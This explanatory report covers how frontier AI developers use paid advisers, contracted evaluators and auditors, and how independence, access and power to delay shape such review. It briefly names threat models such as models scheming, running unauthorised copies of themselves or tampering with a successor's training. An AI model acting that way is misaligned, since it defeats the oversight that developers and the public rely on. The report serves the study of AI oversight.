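# Paid outside advisers and independent reviewers of frontier AI developers

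## Who reviews frontier AI developers from outside

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each company tests its own models for dangerous abilities and mostly decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release. Some outsiders advise the companies, some run their own tests, and a few check whether the companies do what they have promised. They mostly do so at the company's invitation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing depends on developers volunteering to work with outside evaluators.

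### The life of a model

During training, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the huge set of numbers that make up the model, and saves copies called checkpoints. Outsiders with access at this stage can test the checkpoints and examine whether the training rewards bad behaviour, but few have had that access. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, announced one such arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI, examining models during training, testing and internal use.

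Developers often use a model internally well before they release it. Employees have it write code and run experiments, sometimes with wide permissions on the company's computers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) places some of the gravest risks during internal use, since a model with bad aims could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. A reviewer at this stage would examine the company as much as the model, including who can use the model, what the monitoring software covers, and how staff respond to an alarm.

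The next stage is safety testing before release. Developers base this testing on a safety framework, their own written policy on which risks require which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, describes the usual procedure in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The company first tests whether the model crosses a danger threshold, for example by giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Most outside testers first get involved during this pre-release testing, and until recently they often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch. Some testers have had earlier access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its GPT-5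 Thinking model as well as the launch candidates.

Much of what the public learns about outside testing comes from system cards, which developers write and publish with their models to report safety tests. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI commits to reporting outside assessors' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to judge what is relevant. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the fullest survey of the field, that some cards do not name the evaluators and many do not explain how the evaluators tested.

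Anyone can test the public product after release, though not always safely. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found no major developer that offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. They also found that company policies often discouraged this testing.

Developers keep changing their products after release. They retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, loosen a filter or connect a new tool, and any of these can change how dangerous it is. A test result from March may be a poor guide to the product in June. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments cover a single point in time, and that companies often update their systems without giving the assessors access again. They recommend matching the frequency of review to the pace of change: an in-depth review of management and safety culture once or twice a year, a fresh review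 after each training run, release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring for whatever changes daily.

### Four kinds of outsider

A retained consultant is a specialist whom the developer hires for knowledge it lacks and who owes the work only to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum calls this work "supplementation" and gives the example of biosecurity specialists, who can spot a dangerous use of a biology tool that AI researchers would miss. These specialists help the company design its tests but do not examine its claims. OpenAI uses subject-matter experts in this way, having them try a model on real tasks from their own field and feed what they learn into the company's assessment.

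An advisory board is a standing group that the developer appoints and consults. One example is OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which the company set up in October 2025 to advise it on how its products affect users' mental health. Board members may be eminent and may disagree with the company in private, but their advice also belongs to the company, which can ignore it. Consultants and board members are both outside advisers. That role is legitimate, since any company needs frank private advice, but it becomes a problem when a company presents its advisers to the public as a check on its conduct.

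Contracted evaluators are organisations that test models or practices under an agreement with the developer, paid or unpaid. METR is among the best known. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022, in part, she told TIME, because she felt that some neutral third party should be developing these tests. METR tested OpenAI's o1 model for its ability to act on its own and to do AI research, while Apollo Research tested the same model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. An evaluator of this kind has two masters. Transluce, a research organisation that agreed to work on site at OpenAI for six weeks, promised in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report both to the company and to the public. If the two duties collide, the contract settles which one wins. (An evaluator who works inside the company like this, with access close to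 that of its own staff, is an embedded evaluator.)

The main government institutes that test AI models are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They answer to their governments and through them to the public. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that the two institutes' work on capability tests and on safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements in its systems. Brundage and colleagues consider government institutes weak on staffing and speed, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough people who understand the newest models.

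An independent reviewer is an outside body whose selection, income, methods and publications the developer does not control, so none of the four qualifies just by being outside the company. An evaluator or an institute may come close, but an adviser cannot, because the company picks the adviser and owns the advice.

### Advice, evaluation and audit

The same outside organisation can advise a company, evaluate its models and audit it, but companies tend not to distinguish between these jobs in their announcements. Advice is a recommendation, and the person who asked for it decides what to do with it. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, evaluators report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An audit checks a company's claims and practices against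 a stated standard. Auditors might report that they repeated the company's own tests, got the same results, and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure.

An evaluation can be correct and still mislead anyone who reads it as a judgment of the whole company. The evaluators may have tested the safest model while the company ran a riskier one internally, or tested a model with filters that the company later relaxed. Or the public product may be secure while the weights are stored on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could take them and run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors, which is why they want audits to cover the whole company.

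They also grade audits on four levels, according to how much a reader may conclude from them. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks with one system and take most of the company's statements on trust. At the second, auditors spend months, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests, which can expose carelessness but probably not a determined cover-up. The two highest levels, meant to catch deliberate deception, were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. Full audits in their sense did not exist then either, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on its models' sabotage risk among the first at the lowest level.

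The meaning of "audit" now matters in practice. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six US companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord. The auditors' task is to assess whether the companies' internal controls work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). That assessment is an audit, and running new model tests would not accomplish it.

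### Access, independence and power to delay

Three measures serve to compare one arrangement with another.

Access is how much the reviewer can see. With black-box access, a reviewer sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the reviewer can also examine the model's weights and internal workings. Useful intermediate forms of access include a version of the model without its safety filters or a record of its written reasoning. Access also includes what the reviewer can learn about the company from incident reports, meeting minutes and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

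Independence has four parts, and a reviewer can be independent in some but not others. Selection covers who picks the reviewer and who can drop it. Income covers fees, grants, shares and any other business with the developer. Method covers who decides which tests to run and what counts as failure, and publication covers who decides what the public can read. A professor on a public grant may be financially independent but need the company's approval to publish, while a firm that depends on developers' fees may still have full control of its report.

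More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that covers three of the four parts in some detail. Under its conditions, developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control, and the company should not retaliate over the evaluator's choice of reasonable methods. The letter has much less on selection and still lets the company choose whom to let in, which is a serious gap. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and that even an unconditional fee leaves the auditor wondering whether an unwelcome finding will lose it the next contract.

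By the same reasoning, working for free does not make a reviewer independent, because it removes only one pressure on one of the four parts. An unpaid evaluator still needs access to the model, and the developer decides who gets access to the next one. Individual reviewers may also own shares in the company, as many experts in the field do.

Some doubts about reviewers' independence concern their ties to groups other than the developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Contracts would not reveal such ties, so a reader has to look at a reviewer's staff and donors as well as its clients.

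Power to delay is the ability to make a developer postpone, limit or withdraw a model against its wishes. When AISI and CAISI found faults before a release and the developers repaired them, the institutes had influence, but this didn't show that they could have forced unwilling developers to act. Apollo Research, which has an interest in promoting outside evaluation, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the new arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little effect on actual decisions. A commentary in Tech Policy Press denies that review without consequences is meaningful oversight. That seems too strong, because a published finding can warn customers and lawmakers even if the developer remains free to release the model.

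### Why have outside review at all

The developers' case begins with what their own staff know. A 2026 opinion piece in Fortune arguing for outside verification concedes that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies. Internal teams also know how they built the system, so the Frontier Model Forum treats outside assessment as a complement to their work, not a replacement. The Forum adds that few outside organisations can do such assessments well and that the quality of their methods varies.

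The other argument is the need for secrecy, and it is partly sound. A detailed account of how a model might help build a weapon could help someone build one, and each additional person with access to the weights gives a thief another way to steal them. The Forum would therefore give assessors only the minimum information they need, while the signatories of the open letter want assessors to have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

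But the companies have an interest in the result. A developer that finds a serious fault a week before launch could lose money and fall behind its rivals, and the people who must report the fault work for it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They also point to groupthink, in which close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts. They draw a comparison with the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. Developers acknowledge some of this. OpenAI says it invites outside tests partly to protect against blind spots, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2026 that an outside opinion would become increasingly valuable, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be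 enough* (2026). The researchers in that headline thought the company's programme fell far short of its promises.

The two sides do not quite meet. Superior knowledge is a good reason to give outsiders time, documents and conversations with staff, since without these they will miss things. It does nothing to remove the conflict of interest, which would remain if every expert in the world worked for the developers. As for secrets, companies already show theirs to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers under strict terms. So the case for some outside review is strong. Whether a particular review deserves trust depends on its terms, and anyone who has to set one up or judge one should ask, in this order:

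1. Is the outsider there to advise the company or to review it, and who receives the results?
2. Who pays the reviewer, and who chose it?
3. What can the reviewer see, at which stage of the model's life, and for how long?
4. What may the reviewer publish, and what protects it if the company dislikes the findings?
5. If the reviewer is a government institute, how free is it from the company and from its own government?
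6. Can anyone outside the company delay the release?
7. What did the developer change after earlier findings, and who checked?
8. What would it cost the developer to refuse the review or ignore the result?

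## Consultants and advisory boards, and how they lose their independence

### What a retained consultant may and may not do

Developers hire consultants for private advice and write their contracts accordingly. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026), in effect since 23 February 2026, is a public example. It is a general template for contractors. A safety specialist would have to bargain from these terms, but one with some bargaining power might get better ones in the statement of work, the document that defines each job.

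Clause 1.1 requires the consultant to make reasonable efforts to produce results "satisfactory to Anthropic", which creates a duty to the client even though no clause mentions loyalty. This requirement is sensible for most contract work, where the client is the right judge of the result, but it is awkward for a safety opinion because an accurate finding that a product is dangerous may satisfy nobody at the company. Clause 1.3 lets the consultant choose the method but requires Anthropic's written consent to hire helpers. If a government agency investigates Anthropic over something connected with the consultant's work, clause 10.4 requires the consultant to provide the documents and services necessary to assist Anthropic.

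The confidentiality clauses cover information that Anthropic discloses and either labels confidential or could reasonably expect the consultant to treat as confidential. They do not cover public information, or what the consultant already knew or worked out independently. Under clause 3.2, the consultant may use confidential information only to do the job. If a law or court order requires disclosure, the consultant must normally warn Anthropic first and cooperate if the company tries to narrow it. The duty ends five years after the agreement takes effect. Under clause 1.2, the statement of work can extend the same duties to work done before the contract, so an academic who had advised the company informally for a year could have to keep that year's conversations confidential too.

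There is no exception for a consultant who wants to warn a regulator or the public about a danger. American trade-secret law gives contractors some protection when they report a suspected breach of the law to the government in confidence, but a model may be dangerous even if no one has broken the law.

Clause 4.3 of the agreement also gives Anthropic ownership of all "Inventions" that come out of the services, a term defined broadly enough to include discoveries and original works of authorship. A memo describing a fault in a model would therefore belong to the company. The consultant must keep written records of such work, hand them over at the end with any copies, and return or destroy confidential information on request. Outside testers of OpenAI's models have slightly more freedom. They may publish non-commercial research if the company approves it first, according to the contract excerpts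 in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

Either side can end the Anthropic agreement on 30 days' written notice without giving a reason. Anthropic must pay for completed work but need not renew, and the secrecy and ownership clauses continue after the contract ends. Clause 9 bars the consultant from similar work for other frontier developers during the contract and for up to six months afterwards. This is obviously meant to protect trade secrets, but it also prevents a specialist from comparing how two developers are handling the same danger and makes the specialist more dependent on one client.

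A consultant on these terms can be as blunt as they like in private and can resign if Anthropic ignores them, but they cannot tell the public what they found. The agreement does not require the company to reply to the advice or act on it.

### The WilmerHale review

Companies sometimes hire an outsider to investigate their own conduct, which looks much more like independent review. OpenAI did this after its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Altman returned within days under a deal in which most of the old board left and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Taylor and Summers then interviewed several leading law firms and chose lawyers from WilmerHale, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reports.

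The firm had far better access than most evaluators of AI models get. According to OpenAI, it reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board's decision resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development, according to the same summary. Altman rejoined the board, and OpenAI announced two useful reforms the same day, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

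OpenAI did not release the full report, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. There may not have been one, since Tech Brew relays a finding by The New Yorker that the investigation never produced a written report. That would fit OpenAI's statement that the firm briefed a special committee of the board several times. Outsiders have only a few paragraphs, which OpenAI, the firm's client, published. They cannot check the evidence for the finding that matters most to anyone judging OpenAI's safety, which is that safety played no part.

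None of this shows that WilmerHale reached the wrong conclusion. A law firm ordinarily keeps a client's affairs private, and witnesses may speak more freely as a result. But Taylor and Summers joined the board under the settlement that restored Altman, so readers had good reason to want more than the board's summary. The board could have addressed this at the start by promising to publish a written report, with redactions to protect witnesses.

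### How a company captures its advisers

A company usually announces the members of its advisory board, unlike its consultants, so it benefits from the members' reputations as well as their advice. Advisers already owe their advice to the company, so capture means something narrower for them than for an independent reviewer. A board is captured when it stops telling managers what they do not want to hear, or when its members' names become more useful to the company than their opinions.

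An advisory board can lose its independence without bad faith on anyone's part. When choosing members, managers who aren't looking for flatterers may still prefer people they find constructive, avoid known opponents and reappoint whoever was easy to work with. Managers also set the agenda, which may cover how to launch a product safely but never whether to launch it. Members learn about the product mainly from the staff who present it, so they may not know what to ask for. And because the company can dissolve the board, a member who values the seat, like an auditor hoping for the next contract, has a reason to soften an objection now and save a stronger one for later.

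Google's experience in 2019 shows how much an advisory board depends on the way its members are chosen. In March the company named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google ended the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The company alone had chosen the members, and the council had no independent basis for continuing when the choice proved unpopular. This was not capture, because the council never gave any advice and the pressure to end it came largely from Google's own staff.

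A company can also choose members for the support they bring. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) argued that a commission meant to inform OpenAI's philanthropy might have more to do with winning public support for a corporate restructuring. OpenAI was then trying to free its for-profit arm from its nonprofit's control. The commission's members included the labour activist Dolores Huerta and the health philanthropist Robert Ross, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem*. OpenAI later chose Ross for its well-being council as well. His second appointment shows that the company decides which advisers it will hear from again, but it is not evidence of bias, because Ross began as a paediatrician and has long experience of public health.

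The clearest case of a company taking a decision away from its advisers is the treatment of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much broader plan to develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned within days, saying they had urged the company to hold back, and Smith paused the project.

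It is harder to document when a company limits the information it gives advisers, since board members seldom know what they did not see. Much of what outsiders learn comes through informal conversations with staff, which a company can discourage without changing any contract. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that this has happened at OpenAI. The three worked on safety there until the company dismissed them, and their account is one side of a dispute. They write that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before, including with outside safety organisations.

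In 2016 DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, appointed a panel of unpaid public figures to review its health unit, DeepMind Health. The unit built Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of kidney injury. The panel had unusually good means of investigating the unit, including a budget to commission outside work, and it published a report each year. Its first report, in 2017, criticised the lack of clarity in the unit's original data agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust that had shared the records of about 1.6 million patients. Its second, in June 2018, urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Google's parent company, Alphabet, so that its commitments would last. That November DeepMind announced that Google would take over Streams, which the panel had no power to prevent. The panel came to an end, and DeepMind explained that a panel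 for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global effort.

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council consisted of about 100 outside organisations, including groups working on child protection and suicide prevention. It advised the company but had no power over its decisions. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Three members resigned publicly on 8 December, saying that users' safety was declining. Four days later, less than an hour before a scheduled meeting, the company emailed the remaining members to say it was dissolving the council.

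In these cases, the advisers who got as far as advising remained willing to criticise the companies. DeepMind's reviewers, most of Axon's board and the Twitter members who resigned all did so openly. In the documented failures, companies bypassed or closed a board, which supports the parts of the account about agendas and dissolution. A gradual softening of members' judgment is plausible, but these cases provide little evidence for it because they became public through open conflict. A board that slowly adopts its company's view in private meetings gives outsiders little reason to write about it.

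### The well-being council and ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is the best-documented recent case at a frontier developer, though the most important facts come from newspapers. OpenAI introduced the members on 14 October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) and openly acknowledged the limits of their role: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The following month, OpenAI's account of its external testing listed the council alongside outside red teams and the government institutes as part of a foundation for "assessing and governing" advanced AI, although the council had no power to govern anything.

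Within hours of the council's introduction, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The post surprised OpenAI's employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The announcement publicly committed OpenAI to a product within the council's field when the council had barely started work.

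OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members objected unanimously. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways past the safeguards. One pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the members that it would go ahead despite their concerns.

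Figures supported the worry about minors. At times, OpenAI's age-detection system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so the error could have given millions of them access to erotic chats.

OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, saying that it was putting other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed, but it insisted that the feature was still coming. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the reasons, drawing on the Financial Times. Engineers had found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, such as incest, which were difficult to filter out. Some employees doubted that the product had anything to do with the company's mission, and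 some investors thought it would bring in too little profit to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. In this account, the advisers' warnings were one of several pressures on the company.

Other reports give the council less credit or none. Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026), a brief summary of the same Financial Times story, cites employees, investors and a focus on core products as reasons for the pause. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) attributes the retreat to the concerns of investors and internal teams. OpenAI's own explanation, as reported in The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), was that it wanted long-term research into sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments before making any product decision. Emotional attachment had been one of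 the council's main objections, so the advice may have influenced the decision, or at least how OpenAI explained it.

OpenAI kept to its plan for at least a month after the unanimous objection in January, and gave it up only after technical trouble and investors' doubts had made it harder to pursue. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

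The council's membership has also changed without a public explanation from the company. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* listed eight members at the start. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six, still under the name "initial group". Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford were no longer listed. They may have left for ordinary reasons, but a reader cannot tell, and a silent departure does not warn the public as an open resignation would.

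### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta built its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, to withstand several of these pressures. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take that money back after an unwelcome ruling. Members serve fixed terms, and the trustees may not remove them for their decisions in cases. Users can appeal directly to the board, which chooses the appeals it hears, so much of its agenda is outside Meta's control. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts and accounts unless doing so could break the law. However, Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members.

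The binding power of Meta's Oversight Board is narrow. When the board recommends a change to Meta's general policies, Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but may refuse. In 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected to its indefinite length and told Meta to set a proper penalty. Meta chose two years. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board had no power to block these changes, which affected far more posts than it could review. In April it complained that Meta had acted hastily and outside its regular procedure.

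Funding the board through a trust did not ensure that Facebook gave it full information either. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal exposed the scale of cross-check, an internal programme that gave prominent users gentler treatment when they broke the rules. The board then said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming with it about the programme.

If a frontier AI developer copied this design, the easiest part to copy would be rulings on single cases, for instance whether the company had been right to ban a user or whether a chatbot should have refused a request. The decision to release a model or loosen a safeguard is much closer to a change in Meta's general policy, where the Oversight Board can only recommend. A developer that wanted comparable protection for safety would have to give an outside body authority over those larger decisions, which is a much greater concession than paying into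 a trust. (Some companies give a safety committee of their own board a say over releases, but its members are directors of the company.)

### The case for advisers

Advisers can be useful because the company trusts them. Managers will show a half-built product, while it is still easy to change, to someone who cannot publish what they see, and may admit doubts that they would hide from a critic. OpenAI says that it consulted individual experts from the well-being council about which parental controls to build first, and that their feedback shaped the messages parents receive when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also credits work with the council on a feature that lets adult users designate a trusted contact. These are the company's own accounts, but they describe modest improvements that specialists could be expected to contribute.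 An evaluator who received the finished model shortly before launch could hardly have helped with them.

Outside advice can also be arranged quickly. A consultant can start as soon as both sides have signed a contract, and a board member can answer a question by telephone. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026 and was surprised at how fast the model solved open problems in mathematics. By 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had announced a group of outsiders to guide how the company reviews and communicates such results. Setting up a formal audit in that time would be difficult. OpenAI calls the group independent, but whether it is depends on who picked the members and what they may publish without permission.

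Resignation is the one form of pressure that every adviser has. Axon's nine departures made headlines, and the company paused its drone project. The plan had also drawn heavy public criticism, so the pause cannot be credited to the resignations alone, but customers and police departments learned something from an experienced board's walkout that they could not have learned from an anonymous critic. At Twitter, resignations had no visible effect under an owner who seemed to place little value on the council's approval. Resignation also works only once. Those who leave lose sight of the next project, and the company can replace them, as Axon did when it later formed a new advisory council. A resigning adviser also has to be able to explain why. On terms like those in Anthropic's template, a consultant could leave within a month but would still have to keep the confidential reasons secret.

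### Telling a working board from a decorative one

Famous members and regular meetings are poor evidence that a board works, because a company can easily arrange both. Better evidence is something the company would find inconvenient to provide.

- A dated record of advice that the managers did not want, together with their reply. Axon's decision in 2019 to keep facial recognition off its cameras is a good example. If the company only ever cites the board's existence and never its opinions, the board may well be decorative.
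- Consultation while the answer could still be no. Members should hear of a plan before the public does. OpenAI's council fails this test on the adult mode.
- Independent ways of finding things out: the right to put items on the agenda, conversations with staff without a manager present, and some money for outside work. DeepMind's reviewers had such a budget and used it.
- Protection against sudden closure. The company could promise several months' notice, published reasons and a final public statement by the members. It would cost little and would have changed how Twitter's council ended.
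- A written right to resign and explain the reasons in public, leaving out real trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.
- Published changes of membership that distinguish the end of a term from a resignation or a dismissal.

A board might lack all of these and still give excellent advice in private. Outsiders could not tell, so they should not treat the board's existence as evidence that the company's products are safe. For anyone setting up a board, the best item to start with is probably a deadline for the company to reply publicly to its advice. Meta already accepts a 60-day deadline for replying to its Oversight Board's recommendations, and still makes the final decision on them.

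## Who pays the reviewer and who chooses it

A company picks and pays its advisers because they work for it. When it also picks and pays its reviewers, a reviewer who reports a fault may lose the client. It is hard to prove that this changes what reviewers report, because outsiders rarely know what an honest report would have contained. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers could measure the pollution again.

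### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Most of the plants in the later experiment were textile factories. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit in three seasons, sample the air and water, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

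Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that audits sold for less than an honest audit cost to carry out. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, about $480 at the time, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them. The industry went to court to have the audits scrapped on the grounds that the regulator never followed them up, but lost.

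The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The other half carried on as before and served as the control group. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
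- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of control plants, which were still audited under the old system. Auditors there reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Readings just under the limit were convenient to invent because they kept a plant legal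 without making it look suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors don't explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of the plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

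Plants in the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator usually treated small breaches leniently, but threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from an honest report. Companies have less reason to respond to an adverse finding if it carries no penalty.

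The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers did not randomise it separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors would keep the higher pay without reporting more accurately. With back-checks alone, a firm that wanted repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling. They also warn that two years is a short time and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. About three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year under either system, so better auditors did not help with plants that avoided the audit.

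Evaluators of AI models have more room to soften a finding unnoticed than auditors of textile plants do. A pollution reading is a number that anyone can compare with a legal limit, and a second team can repeat it at little expense. Deciding whether a model tends to deceive its users takes much more judgment, and the developer may have changed the model before anyone can repeat the test. The conflict of interest could therefore do more damage in AI than in Gujarat, though the experiment there doesn't show how much more. Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms, whereas Brundage and colleagues count only a small number of specialised private evaluators of frontier models, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. With so few to choose from, random assignment could easily give biosecurity specialists the job of testing a model for scheming.

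### Credit ratings and Enron

Finance has had the same problem with far richer and more closely watched firms. Companies that issue bonds generally pay the agencies that rate them, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that tried to isolate the effect of payment. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single agency. The team that monitored securities after they went on sale judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that set the ratings, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study was a randomised experiment,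 but both results are consistent with a conflict of interest.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required bond issuers to pay for ratings upfront. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee because it disliked the rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency.

A second danger is that an auditor may have other business with the client. The usual example is the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

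Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stops auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It makes a committee of the company's directors, instead of its managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. It also created a non-profit board, funded mainly by a levy on listed companies, that inspects auditors and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, also wanted Congress to make companies change auditors at intervals, but Congress did not. The reforms removed much of the auditor's side business and made a dishonest audit easier to catch, but an American company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

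### Why softening a report can pay

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive that these reforms address. Suppose that a reviewer earns 100 a year from a developer and has found a serious fault. If the reviewer reports the fault plainly, there is a 40% chance that the developer will drop the reviewer, who would then lose five years of fees, or 500. The expected loss is 40% of 500, or 200. If the reviewer softens the report, there is a 5% chance that somebody will expose this, which would cost the reviewer 1,000 through a damaged reputation and the loss of other clients. That expected loss is 50, so the reviewer expects to lose 150 less by softening the report.

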